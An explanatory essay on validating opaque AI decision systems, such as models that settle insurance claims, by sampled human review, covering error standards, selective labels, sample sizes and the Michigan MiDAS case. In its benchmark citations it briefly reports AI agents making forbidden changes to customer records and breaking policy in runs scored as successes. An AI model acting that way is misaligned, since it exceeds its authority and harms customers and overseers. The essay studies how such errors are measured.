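# Validating opaque decision systems by sampled human review

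## What it means to validate a decision system by human review

Validation by sampled human review is a method for deciding whether a company may let a computer model make decisions about its customers without a person approving each one. People who know the work examine a sample of the model's decisions, count the wrong ones, and use the count to estimate how well the model would do on the rest. Companies need some such method for large language models and similar systems, which now decide refunds, insurance claims, credit and prescription renewals, because nobody can check these decisions by reading how the model reached them.

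A model is opaque if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reliably tell why it made a given decision. The cause may be technical, since the billions of numbers inside a large neural network do not translate into reasons. It may also be contractual. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, warns that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys. Software that applies a fixed written rule, such as refusing every claim filed after 90 days, is not opaque, even if the results are harsh.

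A substantive decision changes what a customer gets, pays or may do. Suggestions, rankings and explanations are not substantive decisions. A chatbot that looks at a traveller's booking and sends a refund makes a substantive decision, while one that only explains the refund policy does not, though it can still do harm. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a man who booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded him $650.88, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. Because the chatbot made no substantive decision,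 checking it would have meant comparing its statements with the written policy, which is easier than working out whether each of several thousand refunds was due.

A model that recommends while a clerk clicks "accept" is harder to classify, and two US states set different thresholds for regulating such tools. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, which include insurance claims but not customer-service triage or the mere communication of decisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California's comparable requirements begin the same day but cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). For validation,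 what the clerk does in practice matters more than the job description, so a recommendation that the clerk almost always follows counts as the decision.

Validation means gathering evidence, before a system acts alone, that its decisions are acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters because good results on lost-luggage claims are poor evidence about medical evacuations. The bank regulators also generally expect validation before first use, though they use the word more broadly, to include design review and later monitoring. Their guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. One of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, promises a request for information on banks' use of such systems in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a bank that wants a language model to settle refund disputes can borrow principles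 from the guidance, but the guidance contains no method written for that purpose.

A hypothetical travel insurer receives 200,000 claims a year, and its ordinary staff decide 4% of them wrongly. Using a model instead would save $8 a claim, or $1.6 million a year. A wrong decision costs $300, including the customer's loss, and a careful review by a senior examiner costs $15. If the model errs as often as the staff, the insurer keeps the whole saving. Each additional percentage point of error adds 2,000 wrong decisions a year and reduces the saving by $600,000. Whether to use the model therefore depends on its error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong, which the insurer does not know at the outset.

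### What people confuse with validation

An explanation of a model's decision describes why the model made it, but doesn't establish that the decision was right. Even a true explanation can mislead by leaving out other reasons. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain denials issued by seven rule systems from software access control and US benefit programmes. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred admission. The model cited the assets and the correct regulation but not the home, so a family that fixed only the assets and reapplied would be denied again. Among denials with several causes, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full. In 37% of those, an applicant who fixed everything the explanation cited would still have been denied. The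 rule systems made the decisions and the models only explained them, so the experiment is evidence about explanations, not about how well models make decisions.

When a model explains its own choice, the stated reason may also have had nothing to do with that choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to pick one of several candidate answers and to name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints named something the profile did contain. Rastogi then inserted the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In one of the main run's three parts, this affected the model's choice more than inserting an irrelevant sentence in the same place. In the other two, one of which used a fresh set of models, the effect was not statistically significant. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses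 that explanations can also change from run to run on identical input.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore seem useful for deciding where to look for errors, but they left too many wrong predictions uncorrected to replace a check of the decision.

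A company may still have to explain its decisions. In *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black-Box AI In Financial Services*, Naimon and Stapleton (2024) describe a 2022 warning from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a lender is probably breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if its model is too complex for it to give specific reasons for a denial. A lender could give those reasons and still use a model that makes bad decisions. Naimon and Stapleton add in a footnote that regulators have written less about whether the models work than about explanations.

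Having a person approve every decision safeguards each case, but it can continue indefinitely without anyone learning whether it is still necessary. For the hypothetical insurer, review would cost $15 per claim and save $8 in handling, leaving it $7 per claim worse off than if its staff kept doing the work. The insurer validates the model to find out whether it can stop reviewing every claim.

Appeals correct individual decisions after a customer objects. Colorado's act gives consumers a right to human reconsideration of an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable, by a reviewer who has authority to override the system and does not simply default to its output. This helps the person who appeals, but appeals can't measure the error rate because customers choose which decisions are reviewed. Many customers with a good complaint never make one, and nobody appeals a claim that the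 insurer paid by mistake. Suppose the invented insurer's model wrongly approved 4,000 claims a year and wrongly refused another 4,000. The appeals file would include none of the wrong approvals, however well the appeals office worked.

Watching outcomes means comparing decisions with what later happened. This works fairly well for credit, since borrowers repay or default, but defaults happen months after the loan, and refused applicants leave no repayment record. Claims work often has no outcome to watch. A wrongly paid claim looks the same in the ledger as a properly paid one, so only someone who reopens the file will see the difference.

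### Where the decisions for review come from

A company can obtain decisions for human review in four ways, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble the model working alone. In all four, the reviewers reach their own decision on each case, called the reference decision, and compare the model's decision with it.

The cheapest way to validate the model is to replay past cases. The insurer runs the model on closed claims and has senior examiners decide a sample of them afresh, because staff got 4% of the original decisions wrong. Replay puts no customer at risk, and the insurer can pick out unusual claims that might take a year to turn up again. But a closed file may hold information that the model would not have had when deciding on the first day, such as a boarding pass that a clerk telephoned to ask for. Replay also assumes that the record is accurate. *When is automated decision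 making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes an automated assessment for home care with a field for foot problems. An assessor entered "none" for an amputee. An examiner who saw only the form would have missed this too and agreed with the software. Past claims also can't show how the model will handle next year's policy wording or new kinds of fraud.

Silent running removes some of these faults. The model decides live claims as they arrive, while ordinary staff settle them as before and nobody acts on the model's answer. The test covers the current mix of claims, including those with bad scans and missing pages, and examiners can review blind, deciding each case without seeing the model's decision. Silent running cannot show the effects of acting on the model's decisions. A refused customer might send in the missing receipt, and claimants who learn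 what the model accepts might write their claims accordingly. Silent running also postpones the saving from using the model, which is about $133,000 a month in the invented example.

With approval before release, the model's decision takes effect only after a person agrees to it. This keeps customers protected and lets the company begin to see how they respond to decisions the model drafted. However, approvals are limited evidence of the model's quality, because approvers have already seen its answer and people tend to go along with an answer put in front of them. A 97% approval rate could therefore result from a good model or from tired approvers.

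Sampling after release is the only one of the four in which examiners observe the model acting alone. They review a random share of decisions that have already taken effect, so each error they find has reached a customer, and errors outside the sample go uncorrected. If the invented insurer released a model with a 4% error rate on all its claims and reviewed 1,000 of them in a year, it would expect to find about 40 wrong decisions and miss about 7,960. This is closer to monitoring than to validation, but it can support a decision about wider use if the company first releases the model on a limited set of claims. The bank regulators similarly allow a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete if it adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

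Wherever the sampled decisions come from, they are evidence only about the version of the model that made them. Colorado's act requires developers to tell the companies that use their systems about material updates, and a company that is notified should ask how much of its old sample still applies to the updated model.

### The argument for sampled review

The case for relying on a sample rests on four premises:

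1. Nobody can reliably read the model's reasons, so the evidence about it must come from its behaviour.
2. Competent people, given the facts of a case, can tell a right decision from a wrong one.
3. The decisions they check stand for the decisions they do not check.
4. What they learn is worth what it costs.

If all four premises hold, reviewing a sample gives a company a sound basis for deciding whether to let the model act alone. The premise that the model's reasons are unreadable seems safe enough for present systems, given the evidence on explanations above, although a company can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. The other three are less secure. Examiners disagree with one another, and some claims have no clear right answer. A sample of last month's claims represents next month's only if the claims stay similar. Reviewing 500 claims would cost the invented insurer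 $7,500, which seems trivial compared with $1.6 million, but it would need more reviews to rule out smaller or rarer errors. The following sections test these three premises.

### The objection that people are opaque too

Companies let claims examiners decide claims even though nobody can directly observe how an examiner reaches a decision. Examiners give reasons, but these may be no more accurate than a model's as accounts of how the decision was made. It is therefore unclear why a model should have to meet a stricter standard.

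*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects this objection because models mostly replace bureaucracies, with their rules, records and rights of challenge, and seldom replace one person's unaided judgment. Institutions built those procedures because individual people are inscrutable and prone to error, so human opacity is a reason to have checks and doesn't justify dropping them when an institution adopts a model. This seems right, but it only supports checks in general. The objector could accept it and still ask why a model needs a special test before it is used.

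A better reply is that a model's error can spread further than a clerk's. Suppose that 2% of the invented insurer's claims, 4,000 a year, depend on the rule for missed connections, and that 40 clerks share them equally. A clerk who misreads the rule decides about 100 claims wrongly, and there is some chance that a colleague will notice two similar customers getting different answers. If the model makes the same mistake, it can get all 4,000 wrong, and the results will look consistent, although language models can vary between runs. According to the textbook chapter, a model may also produce quite different error patterns from the people it imitates, so checks developed to catch the clerks' usual mistakes may miss the model's.

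The objector can fairly answer that the average cost is the same when the error rates are the same, and that a company can correct a model once instead of retraining 40 people. Some errors are also easier to find because the model repeats them. A random sample of 500 of the model's decisions would contain about ten missed-connection claims, all decided wrongly, and an examiner would almost certainly notice. If only one of 40 clerks made the mistake, a sample of the same size would probably contain no example of it. This advantage disappears when the affected claims are rare. If the model misreads a rule that governs only 20 claims a year, a sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of including none of them.

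## What counts as a wrong decision

To count wrong decisions, examiners need a standard for what the right decision was. They can use their own judgment, the company's written policy, or what later happened. The three usually give the same result. A plainly fraudulent claim, for example, fails under all of them. When they differ, the choice of standard changes the error rate even though the model hasn't changed.

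### One claim, three verdicts

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer falls ill, cancels a trip and claims $900 for a prepaid hotel. The policy covers illness only if a doctor's certificate is dated before the departure day. The customer's certificate is dated a day late because the doctor's office was closed for a public holiday. The model pays the full $900.

Under the written policy nothing was due, so by that standard the model was wrong to approve $900. A senior examiner would have excused the late certificate but deducted $200, expecting the hotel to refund that much, so by the examiner's standard the model approved $200 too much. Months later, medical records confirmed the illness and the hotel refused any refund. The customer had lost the full $900, so judged by the outcome, the model was right.

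Each standard has a weakness. A reviewer's judgment depends on the reviewer. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had language models triage insurance claims but could not produce a credible answer key, because asking experts was costly and their answers would have varied. Judging decisions by their outcomes avoids this problem but rewards luck. Helzner points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, and the model in the example had no way of knowing that the hotel would refuse. Helzner instead measures whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. This needs no answer key, but a perfectly consistent model can still disagree with the insurer about what the insurer owes.

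The written policy is the most stable standard, and it is what the customer bought. It can also cover how an agent handled a case. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents that file the same disputed transaction for a bank customer. The bank's records look identical, but only one agent tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including insurance. The models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but they reached it and met every procedural requirement in only 14%. The gap is so wide partly because a single breach of any severity failed the run, and another language model did part of the grading.

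For insurance claims, the best main standard is probably the written policy, applied by an examiner to the facts available when the claim was decided, with a list of exceptions that examiners may make. The insurer can then use later outcomes to check the examiners. Whichever standard it picks, the insurer has to tell the examiners which question they are answering. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a second reviewer judged 120 simulated airline and retail conversations on separate questions. They finally agreed that the agent had complied with policy in 83 conversations but had handled the customer's request correctly in only 68. Im chose the sample partly for cases that automated evaluators disputed, so neither figure is a typical success rate.

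### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

A single error rate does not show whether a model refuses valid claims or pays invalid ones. Suppose that 160,000 of the invented insurer's 200,000 claims are valid and 40,000 are not. A strict model that refuses 8,000 valid claims and makes no other mistakes has an error rate of 4%. So does a generous model whose only mistakes are to pay 8,000 invalid claims. The strict model refuses 5% of the customers who were owed money, and one in six of its 48,000 refusals is wrong. The generous model refuses no valid claims but pays a fifth of the invalid ones, which may attract more invalid claims.

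Wrong refusals and wrong approvals also harm different people. A wrong refusal hurts one customer, who may have a hospital bill to pay, while wrong approvals cost the insurer and, through premiums, everyone it covers. A change that reduces the total harm can still make one kind of error more common. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians working with an AI that withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong. Withholding them reduced the overall harm but increased false negatives, in which clinicians failed to treat patients who needed it.

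Im checks whether a task called for a change to the customer's record and whether the agent made one, which separates changes the agent should not have made from changes it failed to make. Without added safeguards, agents built on two 2025 models made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. This method misses a third kind of error, in which the agent is right to make a payment but gets the amount wrong.

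### From counting errors to measuring harm

Even with separate rates, a $50 underpayment counts the same as a refused hospital bill. Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that a model's value depends on what its errors cost relative to the benefit of its correct answers, and that a company choosing by accuracy can end up with a model that does more harm than good. To account for this, a severity scale sorts errors into grades and gives each grade a cost. The scale below is invented, with costs chosen so that the staff's errors average the usual $300.

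| Grade | Example | Cost per error | Share of staff errors | Share of model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Baggage claim paid $50 short | $50 | 60% | 40% |
| Moderate | Valid hotel claim refused | $400 | 35% | 45% |
| Serious | Valid hospital bill refused | $2,600 | 5% | 15% |
| Average cost per error | | | $300 | $590 |

If the staff and the model both err in 4% of claims, staff errors cost $12 per claim and model errors cost $23.60. The $11.60 difference is more than the $8 saved on handling, so the insurer would lose $720,000 a year by adopting the model.

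The costs are judgments, and the conclusion can depend on them. If a serious error cost $1,000 instead of $2,600, the difference would shrink to $5.20 per claim and the model would be worth using. The insurer should therefore set the costs before it knows which conclusion they would lead to.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Reviewers cannot judge a decision by its outcome when the decision prevents that outcome, as when a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because a judge or lender selected them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may have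 relied on information missing from the record, such as the defendant's manner in court, which makes it harder to correct statistically for the missing outcomes.

The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans defaulted, against 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally. Testing a scoring model only on normally approved loans would therefore tend to make it look better than it was. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the default rate among accepted and refused applicants together would have been about 58%, still below 66%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when people applied.

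Human review of refused cases can reveal some errors even when the outcome is unknown. An examiner who reopens a refused loan application may find that the model misread the applicant's income, which is an error whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Experts can also estimate the missing outcome. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such estimates for 1,429 cardiac-arrest patients. Nobody could know whether these patients would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal event had intervened. Three to five experts assessed each case. Shen and colleagues treated the assessments as expert opinion and scored prediction models separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could still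 differ substantially on the unknown ones. A lender could likewise report defaults on approved loans and expert opinion on refused applications as two figures instead of combining them into one error rate.

Differences between human decision-makers supply some real outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose similar applicants go to a lenient loan officer and a strict one. The lenient officer will approve some people the strict officer would have refused. The lender can have the model turn down some of the lenient officer's approved applicants until the refusal rate matches the strict officer's, and then compare defaults with the strict officer's. This avoids guessing at missing outcomes, but it provides no evidence about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

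To learn whether those applicants would repay, the lender has to approve some of them at random, because hand-picked exceptions would again be the safest-looking ones. About 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad, which lost the lender money and left the borrowers with unpaid debts. Kozodoi and colleagues offer a cheaper way to test a model. They assign refused applicants imaginary outcomes based on their old risk scores, repeat this many times and average the results. The imaginary outcomes are only as accurate as the old scores, but they estimate that a lender using this method to decide how many applicants to approve would increase profit by about 8%.

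A travel insurer mostly avoids the problem. An examiner can investigate a refused claim for a lost bag by calling the airline, because whether the bag was lost is a fact about the past. Paying refused claims at random would teach the insurer little, because the payment would not reveal whether the bag was lost.

### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is the result that a model must achieve before the company lets it act alone. The company should set the criterion before the test. Otherwise, a manager who sees an error rate of 5.5% can look for a criterion that 5.5% meets.

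An absolute ceiling, such as an error rate below 3%, is easy to explain and is no easier to meet when a company's staff are careless. But it doesn't account for what would happen without the model. The invented insurer's staff err in 4% of claims. A model that errs in 3.5% would fail a 3% ceiling, and customers would be left with the staff's worse decisions. A ceiling makes more sense when no staff currently do the work.

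The insurer could instead require the model to be no worse than current staff. In purely financial terms, the model could even be somewhat worse. It saves $8 per claim in handling, and its additional errors cost $300 multiplied by the difference between the two error rates. The insurer therefore gains as long as

300 × (model error rate − staff error rate) < 8,

which means that the model's error rate can exceed the staff's by up to 8/300, or about 2.7 percentage points. With staff at 4%, the limit is about 6.7%. At that point the model would make roughly 5,300 more wrong decisions a year than the staff, and they would use up the whole $1.6 million saving. The calculation assumes that both make equally costly errors. With the more harmful mix in the table, the limit would be $20/$590, or 3.4%, and the model would have to err less often than the staff.

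In this calculation, the insurer's gains can also offset its customers' losses. Suppose customers bear $200 of the $300 cost of each wrong decision. A model that errs in 6% of claims would make 4,000 additional wrong decisions, costing customers $800,000 and the insurer $400,000. The insurer's savings would still leave it $1.2 million better off, for an overall gain of $400,000. Requiring the model to be literally no worse than staff would prevent this, and seems the fairer default unless customers receive a share of the saving, for example through lower premiums.

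To compare staff and model fairly, examiners need to judge both on the same claims without knowing who made each decision. Silent running makes this possible because both decide every claim. Examiners can then find the difference between the two error rates by reviewing only the claims on which staff and model disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. But this leaves the mistakes they share undiscovered, so it cannot show that the model's error rate is within an absolute ceiling.

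A third possible criterion is that the model makes no critical errors, meaning errors that no saving could justify, such as refusing to evacuate a policyholder who will die without treatment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents, so that certain violations disqualify a run however well the agent did otherwise. However, a company can meet this criterion more easily by checking fewer claims. A model that makes a critical error in one claim in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing a test on 100 claims, but only a 14% chance of passing one on 2,000. The criterion is therefore useful as a veto alongside a comparison with staff, provided the company fixes the sample size in advance.

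### When one conversation contains several decisions

An AI agent handling a cancelled flight may accept the caller's identity, decide that the policy covers the cancellation, waive a missing receipt, set the amount and close the file, all in one conversation. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 10% of conversations will contain an error. The company could report an error rate of 2% per step or 10% per conversation for the same agent.

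The whole conversation is a better unit for an acceptance criterion than the step, because a conversation corresponds to a claim and the staff's 4% is measured per claim. Counting steps also exaggerates the evidence. If the agent accepts the wrong identity, every later step may be wrong too, so 200 conversations with five steps each are not 1,000 independent tests. Examiners should still grade the steps, since that shows the company what to fix.

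Reviewers also need a rule for mistakes that the agent corrects before the conversation ends. Im's two reviewers agreed to judge policy compliance by the final state, and both then passed more conversations. That rule works for a wrong amount that the agent corrects before paying, but less well for false statements, since a customer may act on them, as the bereaved Air Canada passenger did.

Cao and colleagues assess what the agent did separately from what it told the customer about the policy. They tested GPT-5 and two other models on simulated airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. GPT-5 also did the grading, and the benchmark had faults, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often agents break the rules.

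### When one group of customers fares worse

A system can be accurate overall and still serve some customers badly. Suppose that 10% of the invented insurer's claims come with foreign-language documents, and that the model errs in 12% of these but only 3% of the others. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, slightly below the staff's 4%. If the staff's rate is the same for both kinds of claim, the model makes 1,600 more wrong decisions a year on the foreign-language claims than the staff would. The insurer also loses $16 on each of these claims, or $320,000 a year. Both the insurer and these customers would be better off if staff kept handling these claims until the model improved.

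The insurer can find out whether the error rate differs between groups only by applying its criterion to each group separately, which requires enough claims from each. It should also compare wrong refusals, because two groups can have the same error rate while one receives most of the wrong refusals.

An apparent gap between groups may come from the review itself. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises checking whether a gap is real before trying to fix it, since biased labels or biased case selection can also produce one. For example, examiners who misunderstand a foreign hospital bill might mark the model's correct decisions as wrong. The insurer could test this by having someone who reads the language review the same claims.

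Lenders can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who would have repaid, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but they observe repayment only among accepted applicants. If a lender wrongly refuses many reliable applicants from one group, those applicants will not appear in its repayment records.

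## How many decisions to review

Once a company has set an acceptance criterion, it can calculate how many decisions its examiners need to review. The number depends on how low an error rate the company wants to establish and how much risk it will tolerate of reaching the wrong conclusion about the model. It barely depends on how many decisions the model makes. The calculation is simplest under the unrealistic assumption that examiners are always correct.

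### When the examiners find no errors

Suppose a model gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and examiners review n of them at random. Each decision has a 1 − p chance of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how many clean reviews the invented insurer would need for three bounds.

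| Reviews, all correct | 95% upper bound | Cost at $15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | $885 |
| 299 | 1% | $4,485 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $44,925 |

A model with an error rate above 1% would produce 299 clean reviews less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that, after 299 clean reviews, there is a 95% chance that the model's error rate is below 1%. If the insurer had strong reasons beforehand to think the model was bad, it should stay more doubtful than the 1% bound alone suggests.

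If the examiners find one wrong decision, they need 473 reviews instead of 299 to establish the same 1% bound.

Requiring a sample with no errors would be a poor main test for the insurer, because its own staff would almost certainly fail it. With a 4% error rate, they would have a 9% chance of getting 59 claims in a row right and about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting 299 right. The zero-error calculation is more useful for the veto on critical errors.

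### When they find some

Suppose the insurer's examiners review 300 claims and find 12 wrong decisions. The best estimate of the model's error rate is 4%, the same as the staff's. The 95% confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from 2.1% to 6.9%. The model would leave the insurer and its customers about $2.7 million a year better off in total if its error rate were 2.1%, but about $100,000 a year worse off if it were 6.9%.

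The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided upper bound puts the whole 5% at the top, so it is slightly lower than the interval's upper end, at 6.4%. This is just below the 6.7% at which the model's extra errors would cancel its savings. A purely financial criterion would therefore allow at most 12 errors in 300.

To halve the width of the interval, the insurer needs about four times as many reviews. If it found 48 errors in 1,200 claims, the interval would run from 3.0% to 5.3%, and the reviews would cost $18,000 instead of $4,500.

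If a model is exactly as good as staff, no number of reviews will reliably show that it is no worse, because the upper bound on its error rate would fall below 4% only about one time in 20, whatever the sample size. A company that uses this criterion must therefore allow a margin, and a small margin is expensive. To tell a 4% error rate from a 5% one, with a 5% risk of a mistake in each direction, the insurer would need about 4,600 reviews, costing roughly $70,000.

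### Acceptance sampling

An interval estimates the error rate, but the insurer may only need to know whether to accept the model. Manufacturers have long faced the same choice with deliveries of parts. A factory that buys 10,000 bolts can inspect a sample and accept the delivery if the sample contains no more than a preset number of defective bolts. This method is called acceptance sampling, and a plan consists of a sample size and a permitted number of errors.

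Any sampling plan can pass a bad system, which harms customers, or fail a good one, which loses the savings it would have brought. Allowing fewer errors in the sample reduces the first risk but increases the second, and only a larger sample reduces both.

The plans below are for the invented insurer. In each plan, a good model errs in 4% of claims, the same rate as the staff. A bad model errs in either 14% of claims, which would leave the insurer and its customers $4.4 million a year worse off, or 6.7%, the rate at which the financial gain disappears.

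| Bad error rate | Reviews | Errors permitted | Chance of failing a good model | Chance of passing a bad model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 91 | 7 | 3% | 5% | $1,365 |
| 14% | 200 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.7% | $3,000 |
| 6.7% | 300 | 12 | 42% | 3% | $4,500 |
| 6.7% | 780 | 40 | 5% | 5% | $11,700 |

With 200 reviews, the insurer can separate a 4% error rate from a 14% one with less than a 1% risk of a mistake either way. The better model would produce about eight errors and the worse one about 28, so a limit of 16 is well away from both. But a model that errs in 8% of claims would also pass 57% of the time, even though it would leave the insurer and its customers $800,000 a year worse off. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a model is worth using, though it is good evidence that its error rate is below 14%.

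The plan with 300 reviews and 12 permitted errors protects customers well, but 42% of the time it would reject a model exactly as good as the staff. A company that looked only at the upper bound might not notice this. It would take 780 reviews to bring both risks down to about 5%.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues studied a related problem, checking the human-written labels used to train models, in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They report that people mostly choose sample sizes without justification and often make them small. They also found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees. This makes sense, since acceptance sampling only tests whether the error rate is acceptable, which is a narrower question than what the rate is.

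### Stopping early

If the first 20 claims contain ten errors, there is little point in reviewing another 180. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets examiners stop as soon as the evidence is clear, while still limiting the two risks.

After each review, the examiners update a ratio that measures how much more likely the results so far would be from a bad model than from a good one. The ratio starts at 1. If the insurer wants to distinguish a 14% error rate from a 4% error rate, each wrong decision multiplies the ratio by 0.14/0.04, or 3.5, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.86/0.96, or about 0.9. The examiners reject the model if the ratio reaches 99 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/99. These limits keep the risk of rejecting a good model and the risk of accepting a bad one to about 1% each.

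Under this rule, 42 correct decisions in a row are enough to accept the model, and four wrong decisions at the start are enough to reject it. In between, one wrong decision offsets about 11 correct ones. The test would need about 80 reviews on average if the true error rate were 4% and about 60 if it were 14%. The fixed plan needs 200, but its risks are slightly lower. The test takes longer for error rates in between. At 8% it would need about 150 reviews on average and sometimes far more, so the insurer might stop at 200 regardless and apply the limit of 16 errors.

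At $15 a review, stopping early saves at most about $2,000, which hardly matters to this insurer. Stopping early matters more when each review takes a doctor an hour, or when the model is already making live decisions, because a bad model harms customers every day the test continues.

The examiners have to choose the stopping rule before they start, because retrying a failed test with new claims raises the chance of passing. A model with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-review test on the first attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

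### Does a smaller percentage mean less assurance?

Many people judge a review programme by the share of decisions it covers, and that share falls as the model takes on more work. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it introduces AI. Its review team can't grow fivefold, so the share reviewed might fall from 10% to 5%. The article concludes that a company can keep a documented review process while most decisions pass without meaningful scrutiny.

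On the article's numbers, however, the insurer would learn more about its error rate after the change, because weekly reviews would rise from 100 (10% of 1,000 decisions) to 250 (5% of 5,000). If every reviewed decision were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would fall from about 3% to 1.2%.

Precision depends on the number of decisions reviewed because a decision drawn at random from a model that errs 1% of the time has a 1% chance of being wrong, whether the model has made 5,000 decisions or 5 million. The share of decisions reviewed matters only when it is large. If examiners reviewed 299 of 2,000 decisions, or about 15%, and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.9%, compared with 1.0% if they had reviewed 299 of 200,000.

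The objection is still partly right, because the number of errors grows with volume even if the error rate does not. A 1% error rate means ten wrong decisions a week at the old volume and 50 at the new one, so a bound on the error rate that was good enough before may no longer be. Higher stakes can justify a larger sample, though not necessarily one that grows in proportion.

The share of decisions reviewed also matters when review is meant to correct errors as well as count them. An examiner who checks 10% of decisions before release can stop at most about a tenth of the errors. Volume often grows because a company has started using the model for new products. The old sample provides little evidence about how the model handles those products, and even a new random sample may include hardly any claims from a small, unusual group.

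Insurance Thought Leadership accepts sampling itself. It mainly criticizes companies for treating a sample as a complete system of control without settling which decisions the model may make or who is responsible for them. That criticism seems fair, but reviewing a higher percentage of decisions wouldn't address it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Reviewing very few decisions is enough to detect a system that is wrong most of the time. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used such a system, MiDAS, from October 2013 to August 2015. The software automatically determined that thousands of people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud.

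*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the MiDAS software worked. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and the wages their employers reported, and sent questionnaires to those it flagged. If a claimant did not reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate misrepresentation. It did the same when claimants chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't intentionally given false information. The agency billed one claimant, Grant Bauserman, $19,910 and took his tax refund before it declared its finding void, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

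MiDAS followed fixed rules, so it was not an opaque model, and someone could have found these faults by reading the rules. The case is still useful because the agency later re-examined tens of thousands of the findings, which almost never happens with automated decisions.

The best-known result of that review is a 93% error rate, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) when the agency had examined only some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts: 20,965 of 22,427 findings turned out not to be fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018) repeats the figure while summarising the plaintiffs' complaint, so it isn't independent confirmation.

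The agency's own final figure is lower than 93%. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made entirely by computer, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the fully automated findings that claimants had not appealed.

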